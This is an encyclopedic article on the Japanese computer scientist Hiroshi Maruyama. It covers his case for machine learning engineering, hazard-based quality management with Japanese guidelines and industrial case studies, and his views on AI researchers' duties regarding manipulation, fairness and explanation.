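# Hiroshi Maruyama on AI quality, safety engineering and governance in Japan

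## Maruyama's career and the case for a new branch of engineering

Hiroshi Maruyama (丸山宏) is a Japanese computer scientist. He directed IBM's Tokyo Research Laboratory, was a professor at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, and in 2016 joined Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo AI company founded in 2014. Since 2017 he has argued that machine learning systems need their own engineering discipline. A machine learning system is a product or service in which at least one part got its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. He has also written about managing the quality of such systems, the duties of researchers and governments, and how people might live with machines more intelligent than themselves.

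### Career

In his 2025 slides *人工知能研究の今までとこれから* ("AI research so far and from now on"), Maruyama recalls writing his first program in 1975 on a minicomputer at his high school. He studied information science at the Tokyo Institute of Technology when few Japanese universities taught it, and joined IBM Japan in 1983. At IBM he worked on machine translation, handwriting recognition, XML, web services and security. He was laboratory director from 2006 to 2009, according to the University of Tokyo's *Hiroshi Maruyama* profile. He then spent a year at Canon as deputy head of digital platform development.

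His subject changed in 2011, when he moved to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics. In the 2025 slides he labels the IBM years "so-called computer science" and the later ones statistics, data science and machine learning. He lists statistical modelling, big data and resilience as his topics at the Institute.

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. Ecologists, city planners and computer engineers all study it, and Maruyama thought they needed a common language to say which kind of resilience they meant. The taxonomy he proposed in 2016 has three independent dimensions: the type of shock, the characteristics of the affected system, and the type of recovery. He then identified 25 strategies that recur across fields and sorted them by when they apply. Redundancy, diversity and the transfer of risk belong to the design stage, while training and stockpiling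 resources belong to normal operation. Prediction and early action apply when there is a warning, and detection, damage control and a switch of policy apply once the emergency has begun. The right strategy depends on the case. For example, a spare disk protects a computer against the sudden failure of one disk, but not against a flaw that all its disks share, for which diversity is the better remedy.

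Maruyama joined Preferred Networks (PFN) in April 2016 as chief strategy officer and became a Fellow two years later. PFN seconded him to the consumer-goods maker Kao from 2020 to 2024. The company's *Leadership* page still lists him as a Fellow, and as the director who has chaired its Audit and Supervisory Committee since September 2025. His views on how society should treat AI are therefore those of an insider with a formal duty to oversee a company that sells it.

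### Written software and learned software

Maruyama set out the case for a new discipline on 8 December 2017 at a workshop of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder of research. The agency's strategy centre, CRDS, published the proceedings as *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換* ("A paradigm shift to machine learning-based system development").

His example was converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A programmer who knows the rule, F = 1.8C + 32, turns it into code step by step. Someone who doesn't know the rule can buy a thermometer of each kind and record pairs of readings from time to time. Training on those pairs then produces, almost automatically, a function that imitates them.

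In *ものづくりとソフトウェア* ("Manufacturing and software"), a talk at the Institute's open house in June 2021, Maruyama (2021) described both methods as ways of arriving at one program in a vast space of possible programs. Some programs in that space satisfy the specification. A programmer constructs one of them, while a search tries candidates until it finds one. The search needs some way to check a candidate, and Maruyama pointed to test-driven development, which software developers already used. In this practice, the programmer writes the tests first and treats the program as correct once it passes them. A finite list of inputs and expected outputs replaces the full specification.

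Linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, then looks like a small case of programming. Write the program as y = f_θ(x), where x is the input, y is the output and θ stands for the parameters that pick one function out of a family. For straight lines, f_θ(x) = ax + b, and θ is the pair (a, b). The developer collects a set T of examples (x_i, y_i). A conventional specification is a proposition that a program either satisfies or fails. Here the developer supplies a measure of error instead, for instance

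L(T, θ) = Σ (y_i − f_θ(x_i))²

and looks for the θ that makes it smallest. Three thermometer readings, (0, 32), (10, 50) and (30, 86), give a = 1.8 and b = 32 with no error left over. Real readings scatter a little, so the answer lands close to the rule without quite reaching it.

The family could also be the set of all C programs, or of all deep neural networks with a given structure. Deep networks have far more parameters than a line, but developers can still search them with gradient methods, which adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Maruyama calls deep learning a universal way of programming, citing George Cybenko's 1989 theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem establishes only that a suitable θ exists, not that training will find it or that the examples are enough to identify it.

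Most products mix the two kinds of software. Fukushima, who opened the JST workshop, gave an alarm as an example. In the conventional version, a programmer writes a rule to alert the manager when a sensor passes 90 degrees. In the learned version, the developer supplies many samples of normal and abnormal conditions and training finds the boundary between them, but ordinary code still sends the message. Maruyama's rule of thumb was to write the program when people understand the problem well enough to model it, and to try deep learning when the model is too complex to write down.

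### Three limits of statistical models

Maruyama named three limits of learned software at the workshop, and Maruyama repeated them almost unchanged in 2025.

The first is that a model trained on past data predicts well only while the future follows the same probability distribution. Sato, of the data analysis company BrainPad, said that a supplier's forecasting contract might promise a certain accuracy for a month or a year, after which accuracy drops as the world changes. Maruyama acknowledged that researchers were trying to loosen this condition, and named Masashi Sugiyama, who directed the AI centre of the research institute RIKEN. In an interview for NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), Sugiyama called robustness against such change the hottest topic among researchers.

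The second limit is that training data are finite, so rare events may not appear in them at all. A model works well between the points in its data and is almost no use beyond them. If a deep network is trained on thermometer readings from 0 to 30 degrees, nothing in particular makes it follow the rule at 200. A fitted straight line would follow it, but only because somebody chose straight lines in advance. Customers sometimes asked Maruyama for a deep learning system that could respond to emergencies, and he told them it was impossible. This limit is now the most dated, though it still describes a model trained on one factory's sensors very well. The large general models of 2026 were trained on much of what people have written, and they handle many requests that closely match nothing in their data, so it is much harder to say where their data end.

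The third limit, which he thought probably the most important, comes from sampling. Developers assume that the training data are a random sample from some distribution. A fair die could land on one in all 100 throws, though the chance is only about 1 in 10⁷⁸. Any sample differs a little from its distribution by chance, and this distorts the trained model. No one can therefore guarantee from the data alone that the model is 100% correct. More data make a large error less likely but cannot rule it out.

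In *機械学習システムへのソフトウェア工学の進化*, a poster on how software engineering should evolve for machine learning, Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2018) pointed out that developers often use machine learning on problems with no clear right answer. For such problems, full correctness cannot be defined, let alone guaranteed. This further obstacle strengthens Maruyama's argument, though the argument does not depend on it.

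### Reuse, testing and requirements

Maruyama compared the state of learned software with the software crisis of the 1960s, when IBM's System/360 computers needed far more software than the few people able to program them could write. He said the industry responded with software engineering, developing better languages and methods so that ordinary programmers could do the work. He thought learned software needed similar methods, not that it was unfit for serious use. Companies in 2017 were complaining of a shortage of AI talent, and he wanted methods to come before training courses. His chronology is loose, since FORTRAN, one of his examples of what came out of the crisis, appeared in 1957 and the System/360 in 1964, but his point about methods does not depend on it.

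One of the three subjects he proposed for the new discipline was the reuse of trained models. Developers can copy a trained model like any other program, but they can also train it further on new data for a related task, or average the outputs of several models to get better results than any one of them gives. In distillation, a developer sends many inputs to someone else's model and trains a new model on its answers. The new model performs much like the original but is entirely different inside. Maruyama noted that there was no consensus on whether this counts as copying.

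Maruyama also addressed testing, borrowing the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" from a paper by Google engineers. It means that the data, the preprocessing and the learning algorithm all affect the final accuracy, so engineers cannot show that the whole system works by testing each part separately. He also warned that developers who keep adjusting a model against the same test data end up fitting it to those data. He advised setting some data aside before development begins and never showing them to the people who train the model.

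Maruyama argued that the quality of a learned model could be measured more directly than that of conventional software. Conventional software also has defects, which he put at roughly one per thousand lines of code, and its makers mostly vouch for its quality by showing that they followed a good process, such as holding enough reviews. With a learned model, an independent body could test the product itself, using test data it kept secret. He compared this with crash tests for cars, except that inspectors can crash only a few cars but can examine every copy of a program.

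Maeda, a JST official, asked what was new, since machines that read postcodes had never been perfect and customers accepted them at a stated accuracy such as 99.9%. Maruyama agreed that the problem was old and said the difficulty was getting customers to accept it. Shin Nakajima of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) disagreed. A programmer can state which inputs a conventional function accepts, such as a number between 1 and 10, and reject everything else. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for a set of photographs. Fukushima, who had once developed postcode readers, added that post offices trust the machines because staff can check the results against each day's mail. He also observed that customers who find an error want that one error fixed, which is hard to do in a learned model.

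These replies weaken the comparison with ordinary bugs. A defect rate per thousand lines and an error rate per input measure different things, and a secret test set measures a model's performance only on the kind of data the set contains. By Maruyama's own first two limits, that result may not hold for next year's data or for rare events. Independent testing would still be better than counting reviews, but it would not be enough on its own.

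The last subject was requirements. PFN had built a demonstration in which cars learned by trial and error not to collide. If the developers set the penalty for a collision to infinity, the car did not move. A human programmer assumes that a car should go somewhere, but a learning system must be given that goal as a number to weigh against the penalty. Maruyama therefore argued that when a system learns by optimising a goal, developers must state the goal more exactly than before. He rejected the common view that machine learning requirements are necessarily vague. He thought exact requirements were feasible in a closed world such as the game of Go, but suspected that nobody could write down everything that matters in an open one. He considered this a problem for basic research.

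### The machine learning engineering group

At the workshop, Fukushima credited Maruyama with calling for "machine learning engineering" (機械学習工学). Maruyama had given a talk under that name in September 2017 at the annual conference of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST), of which he was president. According to JSSST's report for fiscal 2017 (*2017年度事業報告*), the talk won one of eight presentation awards, and the society's planning committee pressed for a new research group on the subject.

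By then several people were working on the idea. A first public meeting on machine learning and software engineering took place in November 2017. In January 2018 Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018), including Maruyama and Nobukazu Yoshioka, ran a session on it at a winter workshop in Miyajima. They wrote in their abstract, more bluntly than Maruyama had put it in his talk, that conventional software engineering hardly worked at all for machine learning and that developers were relying on trial and error.

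The society's research group on Machine Learning Systems Engineering (MLSE) started in April 2018. Fuyuki Ishikawa of NII, a member of the society's board, chaired the group, according to NII Today's *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), and the English edition credits him with a central role in the launch. Ishikawa's reasons were more commercial than Maruyama's. Engineers told him that they could not say what a learned system would do until they had built it, so it was hard to agree on a price or a contract. A trial version might work well on trial data but poorly on real data. He wanted customers to understand that errors were inevitable, and engineers to control highly critical functions with written rules.

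Industry took an interest early. In June and July 2018, researchers circulated a survey through MLSE and other professional networks, and received 278 valid answers. NII (2019) reported that 31% came from manufacturing, 23% from software companies and 23% from information services. MLSE held a large symposium in May 2018 and regular workshops, and its first international workshop, *iMLSE 2018*, took place in Nara that December.

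Maruyama increasingly acted as an editor and spokesman. With Takahide Nogayama of IBM Japan, he edited a special issue on machine learning engineering for the January 2019 issue of *情報処理*, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. In their introduction, *編集にあたって*, Nogayama and Maruyama (2019) returned to the software crisis and argued that engineers could overcome the new difficulties as they had the old. As an example of these difficulties, they wrote that a company may plan to have a person take over whenever the model makes a mistake, but it first needs a way to detect the mistake. Leading members of the group wrote the articles, which cover development tools, testing, security and privacy, human interfaces and project management.

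In December 2022 Maruyama gave a keynote on the community's first five years. In his abstract in *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, he dates the community to 2017, so he was counting from the early meetings rather than the society's formal approval. He describes the original aim as finding out which existing software engineering practices carry over to machine learning and which practices are missing, and promises to cover what the group had achieved and what it had failed to achieve.

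By that time the group was also working on training and informing the public. In April 2022 Kobayashi and Imai (2022) announced a Japanese translation of extracts from a US government report on bias in AI, and a mentoring scheme for members who wanted to submit papers to international conferences. According to JSSST's current list, *各研究会の紹介*, MLSE is still one of the society's eight research groups, and its chair is now Takeo Imai of the company Idein, who was one of the four organisers of the Miyajima session.

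## Managing quality by listing what must not happen

In 2024 Maruyama turned from why learned software is hard to engineer to how a project should manage its quality. In *機械学習を用いたシステムの品質管理におけるベストプラクティスについて* ("On best practice of quality management for ML-based systems"), a paper for that year's JSSST conference, Maruyama (2024) reviews two Japanese guidelines and three commercial projects. He concludes that engineers would gain more from a collection of worked examples from many fields than from further general guidelines.

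### From expectations to hazards

Manufacturers first understood quality as the absence of variation between items. When the idea spread to services, quality came to mean how well a product or service meets customers' expectations. Maruyama adopts this definition and extends it to the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system. A system's quality can therefore change when expectations change, even if the system stays the same. He thinks this matters especially for machine learning, because the label "AI" leads some people to expect too much and makes others wary. He adds that alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with its users' intentions and with ethical values, can also count as a quality property in the broad sense, like security, privacy or fairness.

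However, customers can seldom state their expectations in advance. Maruyama draws this lesson from the history of software engineering and cites agile development as a method that assumes it. He therefore starts from hazards, the things that must not happen, and wants the team to list them as completely as possible. No team can list every hazard, but it can judge how likely each listed one is and how bad the result would be. These two judgements together give the risk, and the size of the risk determines which countermeasures the team should take.

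A list of hazards is useful even when incomplete, though Maruyama does not say this explicitly. Removing one serious hazard makes a product safer even if the team has missed another. But a system can avoid most hazards by doing nothing, as PFN's simulated cars did by never moving. The team must therefore also say what the system has to achieve, or list "the car never arrives" as a hazard.

### The AIST and QA4AI guidelines

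Japan had early guidelines for this work. The Consortium of Quality Assurance for AI-based Products and Services (QA4AI), whose members come from industry and universities, issued its guidelines in May 2019. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, issued its own in June 2020, according to a timeline by AIST (2025).

AIST concentrates on the learned component. In Maruyama's account, it adds three properties to the usual ones of software engineering: risk avoidance, AI performance and fairness. A case in *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, shows how the first two differ. Yokogawa Electric's model predicts the thickness of pipe walls in a plant, and a single accuracy figure would not show whether it overestimates or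 underestimates them. If it overestimates the thickness, engineers may miss dangerous corrosion, so a limit on that error comes under risk avoidance. Underestimates lead to unnecessary maintenance, so a limit on them comes under performance.

QA4AI rates the whole system, including the conventional code around the model. Its five axes are system quality, model robustness, data integrity, process agility, and customer expectations.

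Maruyama objects that the two guidelines differ greatly in focus and that some of their properties do not apply in every field. Fairness, for example, does not apply to a machine that works without people. He also points out that the technology changes quickly and both bodies often revise their texts, so a static document is a poor basis for managing quality.

Since then, AIST has mostly added documents instead of revising the old one. The main guideline is still in its fourth edition, from 2023, according to AIST's course notice *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026). AIST's *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025) now covers generative AI separately, starting from two ways it differs from classifiers. First, a classifier's developer knows its purpose and can set quality targets to suit, but the developer of a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to many uses, cannot know those uses. The companies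 that build services on the foundation model take no part in training it. Second, a generative model can reproduce its training data, which a classifier cannot do because it outputs only labels.

AIST therefore applies quality management to the finished service and not to the foundation model. It reasons that very few requirements are common to every possible use, and that a model meeting only those might still be unfit for a particular use. AIST had treated the training data as an implicit specification for classifiers, but for a service that uses a language model, the specification is again a statement of what the service should do, as in conventional software. AIST sorts the required properties into ten groups, from reliability and safety to maintainability, and puts consistency of output under reliability.

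In March 2026, AIST published *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), for systems that take in images and text together. AIST's list of properties for the learned component now includes privacy and AI security as well as the three Maruyama described. QA4AI issued an edition in April 2025, which the software company SmartHR cites in *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a talk on testing products that contain language models.

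These changes partly answer Maruyama. AIST has moved its focus to the whole service, closer to where QA4AI started. But developers must now choose among several documents, and the number is still growing.

### A machine tool

Dominguez, Kawaai and Maruyama described the machine-tool project in a 2023 conference paper, *Quality Assurance for ML Devices*. A manufacturer was adding a learned component to a factory machine. The company's quality process covered planning through shipment, but not installation, operation or maintenance.

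The team began with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in aerospace and other fields that need highly reliable machines. Engineers list the function of each part and ask what would happen if the machine lost that function. A learned component can also fail by running normally but giving a wrong answer. The team used the QA4AI guideline to add to the standard prompts.

They then ranked the resulting risks and worked backwards from each to look for other causes. For instance, if a broken sensor could make the tool strike the workpiece, they might find that a model misjudging an unfamiliar metal could do the same. Lastly, they chose countermeasures by weighing the size of each risk against the cost of reducing it.

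The backward search is the most useful addition because it can find causes that a part-by-part review misses. However, leaving out operation is a serious gap for a learned component, because some of a model's failures will appear only after the machine has been in use for a while and its data have drifted.

### Kao's model of the human body

Kao and PFN built a statistical model of how more than 2,000 measurements of Japanese adults, from height and blood pressure to sleep and personality, occur together. A customer's program sends some values and receives estimates of others. The service has been on sale since February 2023. Bito, Hibi and colleagues (2023), including Maruyama, explain its quality management in *仮想人体生成モデルにおける品質管理* ("Quality management for virtual human generative model").

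They asked what four groups expect of the model. Businesses that build applications on it want functions that suit their purposes. Users of those applications want better health and want their privacy protected. Data suppliers want their rights respected, and the people whom the suppliers measured want not to be disadvantaged.

Several rules follow from these expectations. Kao issues a new version almost every month but keeps each one available for at least six months. Apart from minor bug fixes, it guarantees that a version always gives the same output for the same input, so a customer's application does not change unexpectedly. Its terms forbid basing medical treatment on the output alone. The guidebook also warns against interpreting the estimates as cause and effect. A user can ask how much abdominal fat the model would estimate if she exercised every day, but the answer reflects what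 people who exercise are like rather than how exercise would change her.

Testing was harder, because any attribute can be an input or an output. The 2,150 attributes form about 2.3 million pairs, not counting larger combinations. Bito and colleagues chose combinations to test based on likely uses and kept them secret from the model's developers, much as Maruyama had recommended in 2017. They also compared the model with its training data, both for each attribute and for selected pairs, such as two measures of blood sugar. To test privacy, they generated 1,000 artificial records and found five outliers, none of them unusually close to a real person's record. They cautioned that they had not checked small clusters of unusual people.

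Maruyama describes this project as listing hazards by stakeholder, but Bito and colleagues wrote about expectations, and their paper has no ranked list of hazards. One can restate an expectation of privacy as the hazard "the model reveals a participant's record", but the paper gives no estimate of its likelihood or severity. The case therefore supports Maruyama's definition of quality better than his procedure.

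### A refinery controller

The remaining project is an automatic controller for a petroleum plant. Maruyama does not name the companies, but his description matches a system that PFN developed with the oil company ENEOS. That system is also among the Liaison Council's cases. When the flow of raw material changes, the controller adjusts settings to keep the plant stable. A mistake could stop the plant or cause an accident.

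Chemical engineers already manage such risks with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They ask what would happen if a value such as pressure, temperature or flow went above or below its intended range, and use the answers to set limits for safe operation. In this project, conventional rules apply those limits to the learned controller's output, keeping each valve opening within its permitted range. Maruyama calls these rules a guardrail and writes that they remove the hazards arising from the learned component.

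His procedure might give the following table for this controller. The first three hazards are adapted from requirements in the Liaison Council's case, and the fourth is new. All the scores are illustrative, on scales of 1 to 5.

| Hazard | Likelihood × severity | Countermeasure | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting exceeds the equipment's design limits | 3 × 5 = 15 | Rules confine each output to its safe range | 1 × 5 = 5 |
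| Conditions differ from the training data and operators do not know it | 3 × 4 = 12 | The system displays an "unknown field" warning | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Fluctuations cause so many alarms that operators overlook a serious one | 4 × 3 = 12 | Developers improve the controller until such alarms are rare | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Each setting is within its range, but the combination makes the plant unstable | 2 × 4 = 8 | Separate interlocks shut the unit down early | 2 × 2 = 4 |

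The guardrail may not remove every hazard, because a range check on each valve cannot catch a bad combination of settings, such as the one in the bottom row, or a permitted setting at the wrong moment. The "unknown field" warning can also be wrong, and the Liaison Council aims only to reduce its errors to a certain level. The likelihood scores are the weakest part of such a table, because rare events may be missing from the data and engineers have to estimate their likelihood from experience.

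The companies report that the plant has run well. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021) reports two consecutive days of autonomous operation on a unit that extracts butadiene. Continuous operation began in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A second unit, with 24 key factors to control and as many as 930 sensors, has since followed, and ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports greater economy, stability and efficiency than with manual operation. These results cover the plant's performance, not how many hazards the analysis found or missed.

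### Worked examples against general guidelines

Maruyama concludes from the three projects that each field has its own way of finding hazards, and that engineers should fit the lessons of the guidelines into that existing practice. He proposes a collection of best practices in which a designer could look up a project with similar quality concerns and borrow its methods. He grants that no formal method lists every hazard, so the work depends on the imagination of the people involved, who would be helped by examples of how others did it.

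The projects differ as he says, but they give little support for preferring examples to guidelines. Maruyama does not measure outcomes, such as hazards found or accidents avoided, or compare teams that used guidelines with teams that used examples. The projects also come from his own circle. He co-wrote the machine-tool and Kao papers, worked at Kao, and belongs to PFN, which built the refinery controller. Two of the teams relied on general guidelines as well. The machine-tool team took prompts from QA4AI, and the refinery team used a plant-safety guideline that extends AIST's.

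A designer who works from the example of a similar project will find the hazards that the two projects share, but the worst hazard may lie where they differ. Companies are more likely to publish projects that went well. A general checklist contains entries that do not apply, but it can alert a team to things outside its experience and serve as a common reference for many industries. According to Cabinet Office slides (2025), most of the specific advice in the government's AI guidelines for business cites AIST's guideline.

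The plant-safety guideline suggests that combining the two is better than choosing between them. It draws on both AIST and QA4AI, according to the English edition from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency. The revision added seven worked examples and clarified how the assessment of AI relates to HAZOP and FMEA, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*. Engineers can find general principles, their field's own methods and real cases in one set of documents. Guidance for medical devices is moving in a similar direction. A draft from ISO (2025) gives guidance on machine learning hazards for use with the existing standard on device risks, without changing that standard's requirements.

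General guidelines are also starting to include examples. AIST's 2026 multimodal guideline lists failure modes and countermeasures for product descriptions in online shops, infrastructure inspection and social media moderation. A related group, the AI Quality Management Initiative, published a casebook in April 2026. AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026) covers problems and remedies in evaluating generative AI, assessing risk and training staff, and comes close to what Maruyama proposed. The group has also addressed his starting point, the difficulty of knowing what customers expect. AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ's *AI 品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026) provides requirement sheets that companies can use to agree on quality with one another.

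### Models without a fixed use

All three projects started from something definite: the parts of a machine, the values in a chemical process, or a known set of stakeholders. A general-purpose language model has open-ended uses, and the people it affects depend on the use. Kao's model is in between, since its uses are open but its list of attributes is fixed. A language model accepts any text, and AIST acknowledges in its generative AI guideline that developers can hardly define which prompts will cause trouble.

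AIST's solution is to list requirements for a particular service. A bank's customer assistant, for example, has known users and some obvious hazards, such as revealing one customer's balance to another. This makes Maruyama's method workable again, but it leaves some harms out. AIST does not treat malicious use in detail, and it leaves the loss of human control and effects on jobs to broader discussion. It observes that systems that meet their requirements can still harm the labour market. Maruyama's definition can include such harm, because workers can be stakeholders and losing their livelihood can be a hazard, but he does not say how a project team would rate or reduce it.

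Even for a service with one clear purpose, a team can underestimate the likelihood of failure by testing each case only once. Suppose a model gives the right answer 97% of the time and its errors are random. If users ask it the same question five times, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The chance of at least one failure is about 14%, compared with 3% for a single answer, which is enough to change the priority of a hazard in a table like the refinery's.

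The right countermeasure depends on how the errors are spread. A model with 97% accuracy might have a 3% chance of failing on each question, or it might always fail on the same 3% of questions. Asking again will often reveal scattered errors but only repeats fixed ones. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found many fixed errors. On clicking tasks, a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its mistakes. In one comparison, checking GPT-6.1 against itself caught 4 of its 23 errors, while checking it against a different model caught 14. Repeating a test adds little when the errors are fixed, so a team needs to vary its test cases as well as repeat them.

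Failures also follow patterns across models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models at visual reasoning tasks into eleven causes. On tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. This is good evidence for a shared casebook, since a failure that one team records may well recur in another team's model. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on one model to check another, although two models can fail for the same reason and still give different answers.

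The refinery's guardrail is harder to transfer to AI that generates text. Ordinary code can check whether a valve opening lies within a safe numerical range, but a paragraph of advice has no such range to check. In its multimodal guideline, AIST suggests checking outputs with rules or another model, but rules cover only what someone foresaw, and the other model makes mistakes of its own. The guideline also excludes agents, systems that act repeatedly on their own and change things in the outside world. Japan's AI Safety Institute revised its evaluation guide, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), in July 2026 because of the spread of agents. A developer can restrict an agent to a short list of permitted actions, which is close to what the refinery did. But the more general the agent's job, the longer that list becomes, and the harder it is to foresee what the permitted actions could do in combination.

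## What researchers and governments owe the public

A project team can list the hazards of its own product, but no single team is responsible for harms that come from many products at once. Maruyama discussed these wider harms in *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), an essay for the CNET Japan blog from around the turn of 2020. He repeated the worries of a pessimistic article on technology that the *Economist* had just published: face recognition was eroding privacy, fake news was undermining democracy, and optimisation at Uber and Amazon was making work harsher. He did not accept the reply that every technology has a dark side and bears no responsibility itself. He asked AI researchers to describe the technology correctly, fear the right things, and look at what they would rather not see.

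### Three meanings of "AI"

Maruyama wrote that researchers use "AI" to mean a field that tries to understand intelligence by building machines that imitate it. Companies use the word for products that came out of the field, such as "AI air conditioners" and "AI microwave ovens", although nobody calls a product of physics "physics". In debates about machines ruling the world, it means an imagined general intelligence. A researcher may therefore use "AI" to mean a statistical model while the customer expects a machine that thinks.

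His example was Watson, a system made by his former employer, IBM. *IEEE Spectrum* had reported in 2019 that IBM promised too much for Watson in health care, and many critics complained that it was not "real AI". Maruyama advised researchers to name the technique, such as machine learning or optimisation, and to explain what it can and cannot do. A common excuse for not doing so was that customers do not understand "machine learning". He answered that they do not understand "AI" either, and only feel that they do because they hear it every day. He told researchers not to exploit that feeling to sell products or win grants. Kurihara's (栗原) *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* also traces much of the confusion to the word "AI".

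The advice suits a system that does one job. From the term "machine learning", a buyer can learn that the system's behaviour comes from data and can infer something about its limits. The term is less informative about the general assistants of 2026, because it covers both a temperature converter and an agent that writes software all day. A user of the agent needs to know what it can access and what it does without asking for approval.

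### Which dangers to fear

Maruyama's phrase for the next duty, 適切に怖がる ("to fear appropriately"), resembles a well-known remark by the physicist and essayist Torahiko Terada. After an eruption of Mount Asama, Terada wrote that it is easy to fear things too little or too much, and hard to fear them justly. According to CoSTEP, a science communication programme at Hokkaido University, people have quoted an altered version since the disaster of March 2011 to mean that the public should fear only what scientists have found to be dangerous. Maruyama does not cite Terada, but he too ties proper fear to correct knowledge, which gives experts a large say in what counts as a danger.

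Maruyama thought early debates focused too much on trolley problems, in which a machine must choose whom a runaway trolley will kill. Citing an article by Jason Hong, he argued that such rare cases distract from making self-driving cars safer, and that good engineering keeps a car out of these situations. He is right about emergencies, but ordinary driving involves a milder form of the choice. A car that moves away from a cyclist moves closer to oncoming traffic, so its developers have to divide a small risk between two people.

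He compared AI's effect on jobs with that of vending machines, ticket gates and washing machines, which each took over some human work. He thought robots that learn a job and handle new situations by themselves were still science fiction. By 2025, his list of language-model risks, drawn from a research survey, included possible disruption to employment.

The danger he stressed most was manipulation. Research has uncovered many cognitive biases, which are regular errors of judgment, and advertisers already use them to steer people to particular websites. The more people reveal about themselves, the better a system can predict their reactions, and its owner can choose the message that gets the reaction he wants. Maruyama borrowed Yuval Noah Harari's idea, from *Homo Deus*, of a society that lives comfortably by letting machines predict what each person wants. He expected someone to use that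 dependence to rule, and asked what Hitler or Stalin would have done with social media. He admitted that democracy is full of faults, but saw some merit in the theory that democracies do not fight each other. He concluded that countries wanting peace should not leave technology that interferes with free will unchecked.

The step from prediction to control is the weakest. A shop can predict that a regular customer will buy milk without being able to make anyone else buy it. To measure manipulation, researchers have to compare people who saw a message with similar people who did not, and Maruyama cites no such comparison. Even so, a small effect could matter. If a message reached 20 million voters and changed one vote in a thousand, it would change 20,000 votes, and hardly anyone would notice. That is a good reason to rank manipulation above the trolley problem, but not above every other danger.

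### Fairness, safety and explanation

The remaining duty concerns values that people prefer to leave vague. Developers must turn a goal into something a computer can measure, which shows them where people disagree. Maruyama's example was hiring. Under what he calls fairness of process, an employer treats women fairly if it ignores sex when deciding whom to hire. Under what he calls fairness of outcome, an employer has probably discriminated if the share of women among its hires differs significantly from their share among applicants.

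Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs, and the employer hires everyone with ten years of unbroken work. If 20 women and 40 men qualify, the process is fair in the sense that nobody looked at sex. But women make up half of the applicants and only a third of the new staff, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a thousand cases. The employer could hire 30 of each, but only by treating men and women differently. If the ten years do not matter for the job, dropping the rule might make both the process and the outcome fair. The outcome test also depends on the size of the firm. A company that hires two of ten women and four of ten men has the same hiring rates, but its gap could easily be due to chance.

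Maruyama linked this example to the *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* (2019), issued jointly by three research groups: the ethics committee of the Japan Society for Artificial Intelligence, the Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE), and a machine learning group of Japan's electronics engineers. His text dates the statement to 10 October, but his references and the statement itself give 10 December. The groups were responding to cases such as Amazon's hiring system, which the company dropped after finding that it disadvantaged women. The organisers' slides for a symposium in January 2020 also mention an "AI researcher" who blamed machine learning for his or her own discriminatory remarks.

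The groups' two main points were that machine learning is only a tool that assists human decisions and that researchers are working to make it contribute to fairness. In the Japanese text they also acknowledge that machine learning can increase unfairness whether or not its users intend it to, which makes "only a tool" less reassuring. The phrase also comes close to the excuse Maruyama rejected at the start of his essay.

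He was most interested in the groups' claim that the language of machine learning can make the idea of fairness clearer. Researchers proved a result in 2016 that supports this claim. Suppose a score labels people in two groups as high or low risk, and in each group 60% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people reoffend. The label then means the same for everyone. If half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, the score must label 80 of every 100 people in A as high risk, but only 20 of every 100 in B. Among people who do not reoffend, 64% in A and 10% in B get the high-risk label. Except in special cases, no score can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also make errors at the same rate in both, so whoever builds the score has to choose between the two.

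Maruyama also returned to the car that avoids every collision by never moving. He thought society was under the illusion that a moving car could be entirely safe. If a completed trip counts as 1, a serious collision counts as −w, and the chance of a collision is one in a million per trip, the expected value of driving is roughly 1 − w/1,000,000. The car therefore drives only if w is below a million. Whoever sets w decides how many trips are worth one serious collision. A regulator could set a maximum risk instead, but it would still have to choose the maximum. Governments already make this trade-off, less openly, when they set speed limits.

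Maruyama reasoned similarly about the complaint that nobody can explain a deep network's results. Given the same input, training data, settings and random starting values, a computer can repeat the calculation bit by bit, so a complete explanation exists, but most people could not use it. Citing work by Gilpin and colleagues, he wrote that an explanation must be both complete and understandable, and that these two demands conflict. What is understandable depends on the listener, so the problem is partly due to human limits. Developers still owe people some explanation. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may only need to know which fact would have changed the decision.

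### The argument over principles for AI

Maruyama had taken part in government debates before he wrote the essay. The communications ministry set up an AI council in October 2016. Its membership list shows PFN's chief executive, Toru Nishikawa, on the main council and Maruyama on both subcommittees, one for development principles and one for AI's effects on society. In September 2017 the Italian government's digital team listed him as a member of the I-7, an advisory group of innovators linked to the G7. That month, G7 ministers agreed on a vision of "human-centric" AI.

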